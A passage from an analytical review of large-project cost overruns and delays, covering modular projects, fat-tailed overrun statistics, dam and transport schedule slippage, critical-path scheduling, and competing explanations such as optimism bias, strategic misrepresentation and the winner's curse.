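If trouble in one part of a project can spread to the others, keeping the parts separate should make the tail of overruns thinner. Engineers call such parts modules. The components of a module depend heavily on one another and only weakly on anything outside it. In their 2026 paper, Flyvbjerg and colleagues coined the term "modular native" for a building block that is modular from its conception, such as a solar cell. Repeated cells make a panel, repeated panels an array, and repeated arrays a solar farm. Bespoke projects, which include most nuclear plants and hydroelectric dams, are at the other extreme. The theory predicts that the more a project consists of modular natives, the smaller and more predictable its overrun will be.

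The researchers wanted to score each project type by its degree of modularity, but found no accepted way to measure it. Instead they divided their 23 types into two groups. They classed solar power, wind power, electricity transmission and pipelines as modular natives, and everything else as "other". The last row of this table leaves out IT, using the published figures for each type:

| | Projects | Mean overrun | Share with overrun above 50% | Alpha |
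|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular natives | 612 | 12% | 8.3% | 2.63 |
| Other types | 10,399 | 54% | 18.7% | 0.97 |
| Other types without IT | 5,039 | 33% | 19.1% | Not published |

Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded from the first two rows that risk is finite and predictable for modular natives but infinite and unpredictable for the rest.

Part of this result follows from how the researchers chose the groups. The four modular types are also the four with the lowest mean overruns, and the researchers split the types this way after noticing that those at the top of their ranking were modular. Any group picked from the top of a ranking will do better than the rest, so the significance tests are weak evidence. One test also seems to contain a mistake, since the paper gives a Kruskal–Wallis statistic of 4.55 with a p-value below 0.001, but for two groups that statistic corresponds to a p-value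 of about 0.03.

Pipelines make up 437 of the 612 modular natives, but they may not belong in that group. Roads come next in the ranking and are classed as "other", yet their mean overrun is almost the same, and about one in ten projects of each type overran by more than half. One pipeline project, Canada's Trans Mountain expansion, cost more than four times its 2018 estimate, before adjusting for inflation.

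IT projects make up just over half of the other projects. Excluding them shrinks the gap in mean overruns from 42 percentage points to 21, but does not shrink the gap in the share of projects that overran by more than 50%. This second gap is better evidence for the theory, because a few enormous IT overruns cannot produce it.

The contrast between the two alphas is harder to interpret. The fitted tail with an alpha of 0.97 must begin well above 1.0. If it began at 1.0, (1/1.5)^0.97, or 67 percent, of the overrunning projects in the other group would have overrun by more than half. Between 4,984 and 5,545 of the dataset's 5,596 overrunning projects must belong to that group, and about 1,940 of them overran by more than half, so the actual share is 35 to 39 percent.

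The paper does not say where the tail begins, and refers readers to an article on the same 23 types, *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025), for details of the fitting. In the earlier IT study, alpha fell below 1 only when the tail started at seven times the estimate or more. If the 2026 fit starts at a similar point, 0.97 describes a few percent of the other projects at most. The alpha for modular natives can hardly come from the same range, because only 51 of the 612 overran by even 50 percent. The two alphas may therefore describe quite different parts of their distributions.

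*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* also identifies IT as the only one of the 23 types with an alpha of 1 or less. In a mixture of Pareto tails, the fattest one produces most of the largest values, so the infinite mean of the other group probably comes from IT. By the same measure, railways, dams and nuclear plants have finite means.

The theory remains plausible. An engineer who had never seen the overruns would probably have picked solar and wind farms as the most repetitive projects on the list. Without pipelines, the modular group's mean overrun is only 8 percent, although that leaves just 175 projects. But solar farms are also quick and simple to build, and the comparison can't separate the effects of speed and simplicity from those of modularity. A fairer test would have engineers rate projects for modularity without knowing their costs, then check the ratings against new records. Flyvbjerg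 and colleagues ask other researchers to repeat the test with different data. They also want records for additional types of modular project, in which they include data centres.

### What an infinite mean can signify

No project can cost an infinite amount, because owners run out of money, lenders refuse to lend more, or boards cancel the work. Chen and Wang accept that the financial world is finite but defend infinite-mean models, arguing that they often fit the data better than the alternatives. They list published alphas of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from nuclear accidents and from cyberattacks, and about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta.

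A limit on spending makes the mean finite, but a forecaster then needs to know the limit. Suppose that costs follow a Pareto law starting at m, and that the owner stops paying at some multiple of m:

| Owner stops paying at | Mean cost, alpha 0.97 | Mean cost, alpha 2.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 10m | 3.4m | 1.6m |
| 100m | 5.9m | 1.6m |
| 1,000m | 8.7m | 1.6m |

The limit hardly affects the average if the tail is thinner. The fatter tail would have an infinite mean without the limit, so in practice its average depends heavily on where the limit lies. Almost no project reaches that limit, so past projects provide little evidence of where it is.

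Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, worked out a more careful way of including the limit. They point out that a bounded loss and an unbounded one can look the same in the data, because the two tails separate only near the upper bound, where there are almost no observations. If losses y lie between a lower bound L and an upper bound H, they convert each one to

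z = L − H × ln((H − y) ÷ (H − L))

For losses far below H, z nearly equals y, but z goes to infinity as y approaches H. An analyst can therefore fit an ordinary Pareto-type tail to z and convert the result back to get a finite average for y, which Taleb and Cirillo call the shadow mean. For a company's operational losses, they suggest using its capitalisation as the upper bound H.

An upper bound on a construction project's cost is hard to set. A sensible owner cancels when the remaining cost exceeds the value of the finished plant, regardless of what has already been spent. If the expected cost rises in stages, each decision to continue can be reasonable even as the total climbs far above the plant's value. Olympic hosts find it even harder to cancel, and Denver, which gave up the 1976 Winter Games, is the only city to have withdrawn after being chosen as host. Cancelling limits further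 spending but doesn't recover the money already spent, and both the IT study and the 2026 dataset leave out these losses.

The largest construction projects cannot reach the most extreme overrun ratios in the IT data. A job with a budget of $1,500 can end up costing 280 times that without anyone noticing for a while, but a $10 billion factory with the same ratio would cost $2.8 trillion. The two kinds of project may still have similar tails over the range that both can reach.

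### Forecasting with a fat tail

A forecaster who cannot rule out an infinite mean should rely on medians and percentiles, which a single huge overrun barely moves. Chen and Wang recommend rank-based statistical methods for the same reason, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues want IT researchers to report medians and quartiles. If a client insists on a mean, the forecaster can show it with and without the largest project.

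A P80 budget doesn't show how far costs will overrun in the one project in five that exceeds it. If the tail follows a Pareto law with an alpha of 2.63, the projects that exceed a P80 budget cost 1.6 times that budget on average. With an alpha of 1.3, they average 4.3 times the budget. Two owners with identical P80 budgets could therefore need very different reserves, and each should ask what would happen if the cost tripled.

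Spreading risk over many projects helps less when overruns have fat tails. With thin tails, overruns and savings tend to balance out across a large programme. They balance out slowly when alpha is between 1 and 2, and may not balance out at all when it is 1 or below. For example, the average of a thousand independent results from a Cauchy distribution, which has an alpha of 1, is exactly as variable as a single result.

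## How late projects finish

Large projects often finish late, although extreme delays are rarer than extreme cost overruns. The best evidence on both comes from a study of dams, because it has costs and schedules for nearly all the same projects.

### The record of 245 large dams

*Should we build more large dams?* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2014) compared plans with outcomes for 245 dams with walls more than 15 metres high, built in 65 countries between 1934 and 2007. Of these, 186 generated electricity, and the rest served irrigation, flood control or water supply. The figures came from planning papers and later evaluations by lenders such as the World Bank and American agencies such as the Tennessee Valley Authority. The researchers counted time from the decision to build until full commercial operation, and excluded inflation and interest from costs.

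| | Cost overrun | Schedule slippage |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dams over budget or late | 3 in 4 | 8 in 10 |
| Median | 27% | 27% (1.7 years) |
| Mean | 96% | 44% (2.3 years) |
| 80th percentile | 99% | 66% |

The median cost overrun and median slippage were the same, but the mean cost overrun was more than twice the mean slippage because one dam in ten cost over three times its estimate. Slippage was also fat-tailed, but less so. Planners allowed about six years on average, and the dams took 8.6. Planners' forecasts of time and cost did not improve over the seven decades. Ansar and colleagues called their sample representative, but it covers only dams with reliable records.

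The researchers also built statistical models to predict which dams would do worst. They started with 36 variables on each dam's size, timing, contracts and country, kept those that improved the predictions, and allowed for dams in the same country having similar results. The two variables that predicted cost overruns were the planned construction time and the country's long-term inflation rate. According to Ansar and colleagues, each extra planned year adds 5 to 6 percent to the overrun, but their published coefficient implies a smaller increase for many dams. At Pakistan's rate of inflation, for example, extending a plan from six years to seven adds only about 3 percentage points.

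Slippage was larger in poorer countries, in democracies and for dams with longer walls, and smaller for dams with more generating capacity. Democracies took no longer to build dams than autocracies did, but they had promised to finish sooner. Ansar and colleagues suggest that long walls cause delay because builders must fit them to the local geology, while turbines arrive from factories as identical units, which fits the theory of modular natives. But a search through dozens of variables will find some that predict well by chance, so these results need testing on other dams.

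Ansar and colleagues applied their findings to Diamer-Bhasha, a Pakistani dam with a ten-year plan and an opening date of 2021. Adding 66 percent to the schedule, the 80th percentile of past slippage, moved the opening to 2028. The model predicted slippage of 60 percent, for an opening in 2027. They treated the two forecasts as agreeing and put the risk of further delay after 2027 at 20 percent. However, the model predicts an average outcome, so the risk under the model would be closer to one half. They also wrote that a similar dam in the United States would slip by only 0.05 percent, but their published coefficients give about 9 percent.

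### Slippage in other kinds of project

The consultancy Oxford Global Projects compiled schedules from many countries for Britain's Department for Transport in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020). It measured slippage from approval of the full business case to the opening date, and excluded the highest and lowest 5 percent of results from its means.

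| Project type | Projects with schedule data | Projects with cost data | Mean slippage | Median slippage | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 133 | 355 | 28% | 20% | 61% |
| Roads | 340 | 977 | 20% | 11% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 54 | 117 | 17% | 4% | 40% |
| Buildings | 112 | 149 | 32% | 5% | 68% |
| IT | 1,318 | 5,303 | 28% | 0% | 58% |

Half of the buildings opened no more than 5 percent late, but one in five opened more than 68 percent late. The figures for IT depend heavily on whose projects are in the sample. The median IT project in the table finished on time, while the median among the 36 British ones finished 51 percent late. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that the typical public-sector IT project took 24 percent longer than planned, or almost nine months on a three-year plan. Projects that also went over budget typically took 38 percent longer than planned.

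Energy projects vary even more. Benjamin Sovacool and Hanee Ryu of Boston University studied 662 energy projects built between 1936 and 2024 and found that they took almost two years longer than planned on average, as Hurley reported for the university. Nuclear plants overran their schedules by 64 percent on average and geothermal plants by 59 percent, while solar farms finished close to schedule, according to Power Magazine's *Beyond Traditional Controls*. Recent nuclear projects have done worse in many countries, where the International Energy Agency estimates they finished eight years late on average, Power Peak Digest reported. Energi Media's *'Revival' interrupted* cites a count in which more than a third of the 63 nuclear projects under construction were behind schedule, and others could still fall behind before they open.

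Some of the nuclear delays were predictable. Locatelli (2018), in *Why Are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?*, examined Olkiluoto 3 in Finland and Flamanville 3 in France, two reactors of a new design that their owners expected to build in about five years each. The design drew on earlier French and German reactors, and the seven that Locatelli used for comparison had taken between 5.6 and 16.4 years. By 2018 the expected construction times had grown to 13.8 years for Olkiluoto and 11.9 for Flamanville, and both plants took even longer than that. South Korea, by contrast, has repeatedly built its standard reactor in five to six years, usually on time. Locatelli attributes this partly to the same firms building nearly identical plants one after another.

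There is less published evidence on how late oil, gas and other industrial plants finish. Merrow's failure rates combine schedule with cost and performance, so they do not measure delay on its own.

### Why schedule records are less consistent

Delays are harder to measure than cost overruns because invoices and audited accounts record costs, while an owner can replace a planned opening date by announcing a new one. In 1996, for example, a British project to pay welfare benefits through post offices extended its software development from seven months to twelve within its first year. An analyst using the new plan as the baseline would have missed this 71 percent increase. The government abandoned the project in 1999, when it was forecast to finish three years late. Like most abandoned projects, it has no completion date to record.

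Studies also differ in what they count as late and when they start the clock. The Victorian Government review found that only 32 percent of its transport projects were late, with mean slippage of 12 percent. In the Oxford Global Projects data, about 60 percent of rail projects and 70 percent of roads were late. The Victorian consultants ignored delays of up to six months, and they counted a project promised for "2020" as on time if it opened at any point that year. They also measured the schedule from the first public announcement, so the same delay is a smaller percentage of it. An opening one year late is 25 percent slippage on a four-year construction plan, but 17 percent if the project was announced two years before construction.

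Locatelli considers construction time a better basis than cost for comparing nuclear plants, because it needs no adjustment for inflation, currencies or financing. That is true of how long a plant took to build, but measuring how late it finished also requires a reliable record of the original schedule. Such records are scarcer than budgets, as the sample sizes in the table suggest. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also collected schedule data for their 2026 dataset, but published only the cost results.

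### Parallel tasks and the critical path

A project can be likely to finish late even if each of its parts is likely to finish on time. Suppose ten teams work in parallel and the next stage cannot start until all have finished. If each has a 90 percent chance of finishing on time and their delays are independent, the chance that all ten finish on time is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. With 20 teams, it is about 12 percent. For ten teams to have a 90 percent chance of all finishing on time, each would need a chance of about 99 percent.

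Teams that finish early do not make up for those that finish late when the next stage needs all of them. Suppose there are ten teams, each equally likely to finish a month early or a month late, independently of the others. Each team is on time on average, but the next stage starts a month late unless all ten finish early, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance.

In practice, a storm or a strike can delay several teams at once. If the ten teams were always late together, the chance of starting the next stage on time would be 90 percent, so with partly shared causes of delay it would be between 35 and 90 percent. The same uncertainty applies to Flyvbjerg's estimate, cited in *A Hetero-functional Graph Theory Perspective of Engineering Management of Mega-Projects* (2025), that about one megaproject in a thousand succeeds completely. He multiplied the one-in-ten chances of staying within budget, finishing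 on time and delivering the promised benefits. If good managers tend to achieve all three together, the true share could be much higher.

Most schedules also contain tasks that must follow one another. The critical path is the longest such chain, which sets the finish date. Float is the time by which a task can slip without delaying that date. A hypothetical power station shows how they work:

| Task | Duration | Earliest start | Latest finish | Float |
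|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations | 6 months | Month 0 | Month 6 | None |
| Building | 12 months | Month 6 | Month 18 | None |
| Making and delivering the turbine | 15 months | Month 0 | Month 18 | 3 months |
| Connecting the site to the grid | 20 months | Month 0 | Month 26 | 6 months |
| Installing the turbine | 8 months | Month 18 | Month 26 | None |
| Commissioning | 4 months | Month 26 | Month 30 | None |

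The foundations, building, installation and commissioning form the critical path, which takes 30 months. The turbine has three months of slack, so the power station still opens on time if the turbine is two months late. If it is five months late, the station opens two months late and the turbine becomes part of the critical path.

A late delivery can hold up a whole site even if the item stays within budget. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) models a nuclear plant that finishes 26 months late. Equipment suppliers cause 40 percent of its delay but only 11 percent of its cost overrun.

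### Late discovery

Early delays use up a project's float without moving the opening date, so anyone who watches only that date can miss them. That leaves less float to absorb the next delay. A project can look on time for years and then start slipping month after month, even though its teams are working no worse than before.

During commissioning, engineers test a plant's systems, first separately and then together. They may find faults that builders made years earlier, such as miswired cables or control systems that cannot exchange data. Fixing them can require opening up finished work and repeating tests. There is usually no other work left to do during repairs, so each week of repairs delays the opening by a week.

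Faults are especially likely where one contractor's work meets another's. Crossrail, a railway under London, had 36 main contracts, and the Victorian consultants found that all of them had to expand, mostly to cover work the original contracts had left out. A former chair of the company building it said "everything is different in every station". Engineers who solved a problem at one station therefore could not assume the same solution would work at the next.

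### First operation, full operation and planned output

A project can have at least three finish dates. It reaches first operation when some part starts working, such as one turbine in a power station, and full operation when every part is in service. It reaches planned output when it produces as much as its owner promised, which can take months or years longer as operators fix faults and learn to run the equipment.

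Consider a hypothetical dam with six turbines, on which construction starts in January 2024:

| Milestone | Planned date | Actual date | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First turbine generates electricity | January 2030 | January 2030 | None |
| All six turbines in service | January 2031 | October 2031 | 9 months (11%) |
| Planned annual output reached | January 2032 | January 2034 | 24 months (25%) |

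The owner could truthfully announce that the dam had started on time, even though customers got the full supply of electricity two years later than planned.

The World Commission on Dams, cited by Ansar and colleagues, found that large hydropower dams generated on average 80 percent of their target output in their first year of commercial operation. Ansar and colleagues measure schedule slippage only up to full operation, so their figures leave out any later delay in reaching the planned output.

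A finished project can still have low output. Oxford Global Projects found that new railways carried on average 25 percent fewer passengers than forecast, in most cases based on first-year counts. A railway may have few passengers because forecasters overestimated demand, even if every train runs as planned. By contrast, if a factory has plenty of orders but faulty machines, more time to fix the machines may solve the problem.

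### What delay costs, and what speed costs

A delay costs money even if the remaining work is no more expensive. Locatelli points out that a nuclear project must pay every day for thousands of workers and costly equipment such as cranes. The owner also waits longer for income while interest builds up. An owner who has borrowed $10 billion at 6 percent owes another $600 million in interest if the finished plant stands idle for a year. Imperial College London's *Construction delays make new nuclear power plants costlier than ever* explains that planners often assess nuclear plants by their "overnight" cost, which assumes construction on time, usually within five years.

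Delay also exposes more of the spending to inflation. Pakistan's Tarbela dam was due to be fully operational in 1976 but took until 1984. Prices in Pakistan rose by 380 percent between the dam's start in 1968 and its completion. Before adjusting for inflation, the dam cost nearly four times its budget, so inflation probably explains most of the increase.

Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl (2004), in *What Causes Cost Overrun in Transport Infrastructure Projects?*, studied 101 projects that took less than 13 years from the decision to build until opening. Each extra year was associated with another 4.64 percentage points of cost overrun, or 3.28 points when they compared projects in the same part of the world. They concluded that a year's delay would add about $46 million to the cost of a $1 billion project.

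That conclusion goes further than the data support, because they measure how long projects took rather than how late they were. A project planned for ten years and finished on time counts as longer than one planned for six years that took eight. *Different Cost Performance* (2013), a study of 78 Dutch projects, tested duration and delay separately. Each extra year of construction was associated with 3.74 more percentage points of cost overrun. The estimate for each year of delay was similar, at 3.55 points, but too uncertain to rule out no effect. Neither study isolates the cost of the delay itself, because a project that turns out to need more work will both take longer and cost more.

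Longer planned schedules may not raise costs by themselves either. In the Oxford Global Projects data, the expected cost overrun was 13 percent for transport projects planned to take three years and 30 percent for those planned to take ten. But the link was no longer statistically significant once the analysts allowed for project type. Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl had earlier found instead that project type stopped mattering once they allowed for duration, but they used actual durations, which already include any delays.

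Owners can often recover lost time by paying for overtime, extra shifts and faster deliveries. Suppose each month of delay to the hypothetical power station costs the owner $50 million, and finishing the building a month sooner costs $20 million. It makes sense to pay to finish the building up to three months sooner. Beyond that, the building would be ready before the turbine, so speeding it up further would gain nothing unless the turbine also came sooner.

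Haste can also cause delays. Locatelli summarises Merrow's list of seven mistakes that ruin megaprojects, one of which is pressure to shorten the schedule. Crews who start before the design is complete may have to redo their work. Owners can also spend more to finish on time, as Olympic hosts do, so opening on schedule doesn't prove that the estimate was good.

### Whether long projects slip more

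Dams with longer planned schedules slipped by a smaller percentage, even though longer projects have more time to go wrong. The relationship was weak, and part of it may arise because underestimating how long a dam will take produces both a short plan and a large percentage delay. The dams that took longest to build did slip by more, but this is partly because their construction times include the delays.

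A long project can overrun its schedule by a smaller percentage than a short one and still finish many more months late. A ten-year project that overruns by 20 percent is two years late, while a two-year project that overruns by 40 percent is less than ten months late. A customer waiting for electricity needs the forecast in months as well as in percent.

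## Why estimates run low

The savings on some projects fall far short of the overruns on others, whereas random estimating errors would roughly cancel out. In the largest Oxford dataset, only about half of the projects cost more than their estimates, yet the mean overrun was 51 percent. Researchers have offered five main explanations: planners are too optimistic, promoters lie, owners choose the proposals with the lowest estimates, projects grow during design, and owners commit themselves before they have prepared. Several can apply to the same project, but they call for different remedies, and some should affect a private company less than a government.

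### The planning fallacy

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) coined the term "planning fallacy" for the tendency of scientists and writers to underestimate how long their work will take, even after long experience of missing deadlines. They argued that this happens because planners focus on the details of their own case and neglect how similar cases turned out.

A plan built from details tends to leave out things that could go wrong. A building will be finished on time only if no delivery is late, no union strikes and the weather stays normal. Each problem is unlikely, but there are many of them. Suppose a project faces 20 independent risks, each with a 5 percent chance of happening and each adding 10 percent to the cost. Each risk will probably not happen, so a planner who budgets for the most likely outcome of each adds nothing. Yet the chance that at least one happens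 is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent, and the average extra cost is 10 percent.

Adding a contingency rarely corrects a low estimate, because people start from the plan and adjust too little. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes an experiment in which estate agents valued a house after touring it and reading ten pages about it. The experimenters changed only the listing price, by up to 11 percent in either direction, and the agents' valuations moved with it, although the agents insisted that it had made no difference.

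The best experimental evidence comes from *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), in which 37 students predicted when they would hand in their theses. On average they predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, and fewer than a third finished by the date they had given. They also gave a date for the case in which everything went "as poorly as it possibly could", and fewer than half finished by then.

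In a later experiment, reminding students how late they had finished past assignments did not make them more realistic. The bias disappeared only when they also had to work out what those experiences implied for the new assignment. Their forecasts were still no more accurate, because some were now too long instead of too short. Outsiders overestimated how long others would take. Students predicted that a computer assignment would take them 5.5 days and it took 6.8, while other students who read about them predicted 8.5.

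Kahneman made the same mistake when he and several colleagues expected to write a textbook in about two years. One of them, who knew of similar books, then told the group that none had taken less than seven years and that about 40 percent were never finished. They carried on as before, and the book took eight years.

Large projects differ from student assignments because professionals prepare the estimates and other people check them. In *Survival of the Un-fittest*, Flyvbjerg (2009) doubted that a whole profession would repeat the same mistake for decades without learning from it. Chen, Ahiaga-Dagbui and colleagues (2023) found in *Toward a Deeper Understanding of Optimism Bias and Transport Project Cost Overrun* that researchers have hardly studied optimism inside the institutions that appraise transport projects. In *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era*, Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui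 (2019) argued that the evidence for the planning fallacy in projects comes from flawed methods.

These objections weaken the case but don't refute it. Kahneman and Tversky cite a study of engineers who underestimated how long power station repairs would take, and note that the fallacy often appears even when people face a penalty for underestimating. Professionals also learn slowly when a project takes ten years, because the estimator may have changed jobs before the final cost is known. But nobody has measured how much of the average overrun comes from optimism.

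### Managers who think their project is unique

Kahneman and Tversky expected planners to neglect past cases most when their own seemed special. In *Uniqueness Bias* (2024), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues tested this on 219 completed IT projects, 213 of them private. They asked each manager to rate the project from one to ten on how unique and hard to compare with others it was, then compared the ratings with the projects' results.

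Each extra point on the scale was associated with a cost overrun about five percentage points higher. The fitted line runs from about 6 percent under budget for projects rated one to 38 percent over for those rated ten. The researchers reported that the risk of an extreme overrun, defined as 76 percent or more, rose from 1 percent to 37 percent across the scale, although their published coefficients imply about 30 percent at the top. They found no link between the ratings and delays.

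The main difficulty is that the managers gave their ratings after the projects had ended, when a manager whose budget had doubled had good reason to call the project unique. Flyvbjerg and colleagues concede that they cannot statistically rule out that the overruns influenced the ratings, but they think it more likely that the belief in uniqueness caused the overruns. They point out that the ratings also correlated with features such as unknowns in the design and shifting requirements.

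Those features suggest that managers may have used "unique" to mean "difficult". The researchers found a precedent for each of the 59 projects rated seven or higher. However, 18 of the 23 projects rated nine or ten replaced complex old computer systems, which can be hard even if other companies have done it. The researchers report that, once they had allowed for perceived uniqueness, complexity and shifting requirements did not help to explain extreme overruns. But only about 27 projects had extreme overruns, too few to test several overlapping causes reliably.

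A manager's claim that a project is unique is a useful warning of cost overruns, whatever the reason for the claim. But the study does not show that changing the manager's mind would lower the cost.

### Strategic misrepresentation

A promoter can win approval for a project by understating its cost, and by the time the true cost emerges it is often too late to stop. Researchers call this strategic misrepresentation. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) made the best-known case for it in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, a study of 258 transport projects. They reasoned that honest mistakes would be too high about as often as too low, and would shrink as methods improved. But 86 percent of the projects cost more than estimated, and accuracy had not improved in 70 years. They concluded that lying was the best explanation, but conceded that they had not finally proved it.

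Promoters can produce a low estimate without inventing figures by leaving out the cost of safety work, environmental protection or difficult ground, then adding it back gradually after approval. Critics call this "salami tactics". The incentive to underestimate can exist at several levels. A city that wants a tunnel, for example, competes with other cities for state money and knows more than the state about the likely cost. The city's consultants know even more, and they want to work on its next project.

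In a few cases there is direct evidence that estimates were deliberately set low. Joe Cahill, premier of the Australian state of New South Wales, publicised a budget of 7 million Australian dollars for the Sydney Opera House. Construction began in 1959, before the drawings were complete, because Cahill wanted the work to be too far advanced for a successor to stop. The building opened in 1973 and cost 102 million dollars. The architect's son later said that politics had kept the published budget to an eighth of the real one, and that the real overrun was therefore only about 100 percent.

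Private promoters can have the same motive when they raise other people's money. In 1987 Eurotunnel, the company behind the Channel Tunnel, told investors that 10 percent was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. The project cost about twice its forecast. Eurotunnel's share price more than tripled before the overruns became known, then fell by two thirds. Flyvbjerg leaves open whether the company misled investors deliberately.

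An overrun alone is poor evidence that the estimator lied, because the estimator may have believed the figure. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui said that "no evidence at all" supported delusion and deception as the main explanations (Forster, 2018, *Academics clash over causes of transport project cost rises*). Their claim is too strong, given cases like Sydney, but a handful of cases cannot show how much deception adds to the average overrun.

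The Swedish Transport Administration plans and builds Sweden's main roads and railways. Eliasson (2024) points out in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* that the agency has little reason to understate costs, because its budget does not depend on the estimates for individual projects. He is affiliated with the agency, so he is not a neutral source. The agency's early estimates still proved far too low on average. Local promoters may account for part of this, since they have reason to play down costs, and the government sometimes orders the agency to include a project before anyone has assessed it properly.

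### Selection

An owner who chooses between proposals by estimated cost will tend to choose one whose estimate is too low. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) showed in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* that this can produce systematic overruns even if nobody is biased or dishonest. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

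Suppose two proposals would each cost $100 million. Independent estimators price them without bias, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $20 million. The owner picks the proposal with the lower estimate.

- The average of the two estimates is $100 million, give or take random error.
- The difference between them has a standard deviation of 20 × √2, or $28.3 million, so the average gap is 28.3 × √(2/π), or $22.6 million.
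- The lower estimate is half the gap below the average of the two, so its expected value is 100 − 11.3, or $88.7 million.

The chosen estimate is therefore about 11 percent too low on average. An owner who made many such choices would spend about 13 percent more in total than estimated (100 ÷ 88.7 ≈ 1.13). The rejected estimates would be about 11 percent too high, but nobody would find out, because nobody would build those projects.

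The effect grows with the number of proposals:

| Equally costly proposals | Average chosen estimate | Total spending above estimates | Share of chosen projects that overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100.0m | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | $88.7m | 13% | 75% |
| 3 | $83.1m | 20% | 88% |
| 5 | $76.7m | 30% | 97% |
| 10 | $69.2m | 44% | 99.9% |

With three proposals to choose from, honest estimators produce a record much like the one in the 2002 paper, where 86 percent of projects overran and the mean overrun was 28 percent. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors were therefore wrong to treat a record made up mostly of overruns as evidence against honest error. The lack of improvement over time doesn't rule out honest error either, because selection would keep producing overruns as long as early estimates stayed equally rough.

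The example exaggerates the effect in one respect, because real proposals differ in cost, and an owner will probably choose one that is far cheaper than the rest whatever the errors. Eliasson and Fosgerau therefore ran simulations with 461 road and rail proposals that had competed for places in Sweden's national plan. They treated the official costs and benefits as the true ones, added random errors, and selected the 100 proposals with the highest apparent benefit-cost ratios. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30 percent, the selected projects overran by about 15 percent on average, and at 50 percent they overran by around 30 percent. In a larger pool where only one proposal in ten was selected, a standard deviation of 40 percent produced overruns of almost 40 percent.

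Eliasson and Fosgerau also proved that the bias arises whenever noisy estimates influence the choice, even if politics and other considerations matter too. A stricter test for approval increases the bias. The selected projects tend to turn out worse than estimated, but choosing by estimates is still better than choosing at random because those projects are better on average than the rest.

Their simulations show that selection could explain typical overruns, but they don't establish that it does. They had no records of forecasts and outcomes for both selected and rejected projects, so they had to assume how large the estimating errors were. They also accept that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception. Selection is also a poor fit for the distribution of overruns. If estimating errors are symmetrical, strong selection should make most projects overrun by moderate amounts, but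 in the 2026 Oxford dataset only about half overran, and a minority with very large overruns accounts for much of the mean overrun. Selection could still matter a great deal for particular types of project, such as railways that compete for a fixed budget.

### Changes of scope

Many construction scholars start from the observation that the finished project is rarely the one planners first priced. TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* reported that Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui divide the field into "evolutionists", who attribute overruns to changes in a project's scope and definition between conception and completion, and "psycho-strategists", who attribute them to deception and optimism. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui say the choice between error and lying is a false one because it ignores how owners procure large projects.

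The Blue Line, a light railway in Los Angeles, is a typical example of a project that grew after its first estimate. Its planners added safer road crossings, better pavements, new fences and improvements to nearby streets, which made the railway safer but more expensive. Such changes can set off others, so assigning each dollar of an overrun to a single cause can be misleading. In *Cost overruns in transportation infrastructure projects*, Love, Ahiaga-Dagbui and Irani (2016) therefore called for a probabilistic account in which causes can depend on one another.

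Some of the best data on when costs rise comes from Sweden, where Eliasson followed 292 road and rail investments through successive national plans, adjusting for construction prices. Between entering the plan and being ready for construction, the average estimate rose by almost 60 percent. Half of the estimates fell or rose by no more than 20 percent, while a quarter rose by more than 50 percent. After the government gave the final go-ahead, costs rose little on average. Among 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022, the average overrun from that point was 4 percent and the median 1 percent.

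This pattern supports the view that most cost growth happens while planners are still working out what to build, although Eliasson cites a study of Italian projects in which large overruns came during construction. The pattern also does not explain why the changes so rarely save money, since engineers who learn more about a site should sometimes find that the ground is better than they feared or that a smaller station would be enough.

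Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that biased planning is the underlying cause of overruns and that scope changes are only a symptom. Planners cannot know which changes a project will need, but they know from other projects that there will be some, and they could allow for them. This is a fair criticism of the estimates, but it does not show that planners are psychologically biased. Eliasson found that early Swedish estimates were close to the most common outcome, which is well below the average when a few projects grow enormously and none can cost less than zero. An estimator can reasonably report the most common outcome, but a budget that adds up such estimates will still be too small.

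Nobody can say how much of the Swedish cost growth paid for something useful, because project documents rarely give the cost of each change. At best, they usually list what planners added or removed.

### Commitment before preparation

Edward Merrow, whose firm studies industrial megaprojects, puts much of the blame on owners who commit to build before they have finished preparing. This preparation, which companies often call front-end loading, includes surveying the site, deciding what the plant is for, completing the basic engineering and planning the work. An owner who skips part of it still needs a budget, so the estimators fill the gaps with assumptions, some of which prove wrong during construction.

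In early work at RAND, Merrow studied 44 chemical process plants that used new technology and were owned by companies such as 3M, DuPont and Texaco. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that the plants cost more than twice their initial estimates, and that managers still underestimated the cost of finishing at every later stage. A year after starting up, about half of the plants produced less than 75 percent of their planned output, so the owners had misjudged the technology as well as the cost.

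Early commitment also changes how people behave. The Swedish government can stop a project at three points in the planning process, but it rarely does. Planners then concentrate on getting the project built and lose interest in cheaper designs. Landowners and municipalities whose consent the project needs can demand expensive additions, because they know the government will not walk away. Eliasson regards this lock-in as the root of the problem, since it makes optimism, lies and selection more harmful. If the government could easily cancel a project once its estimate had doubled, a low first estimate would do much less harm.

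Evidence from Norway suggests that better checks help. According to studies that Eliasson cites, overruns there fell sharply after the government began requiring outside experts to review early cost estimates.

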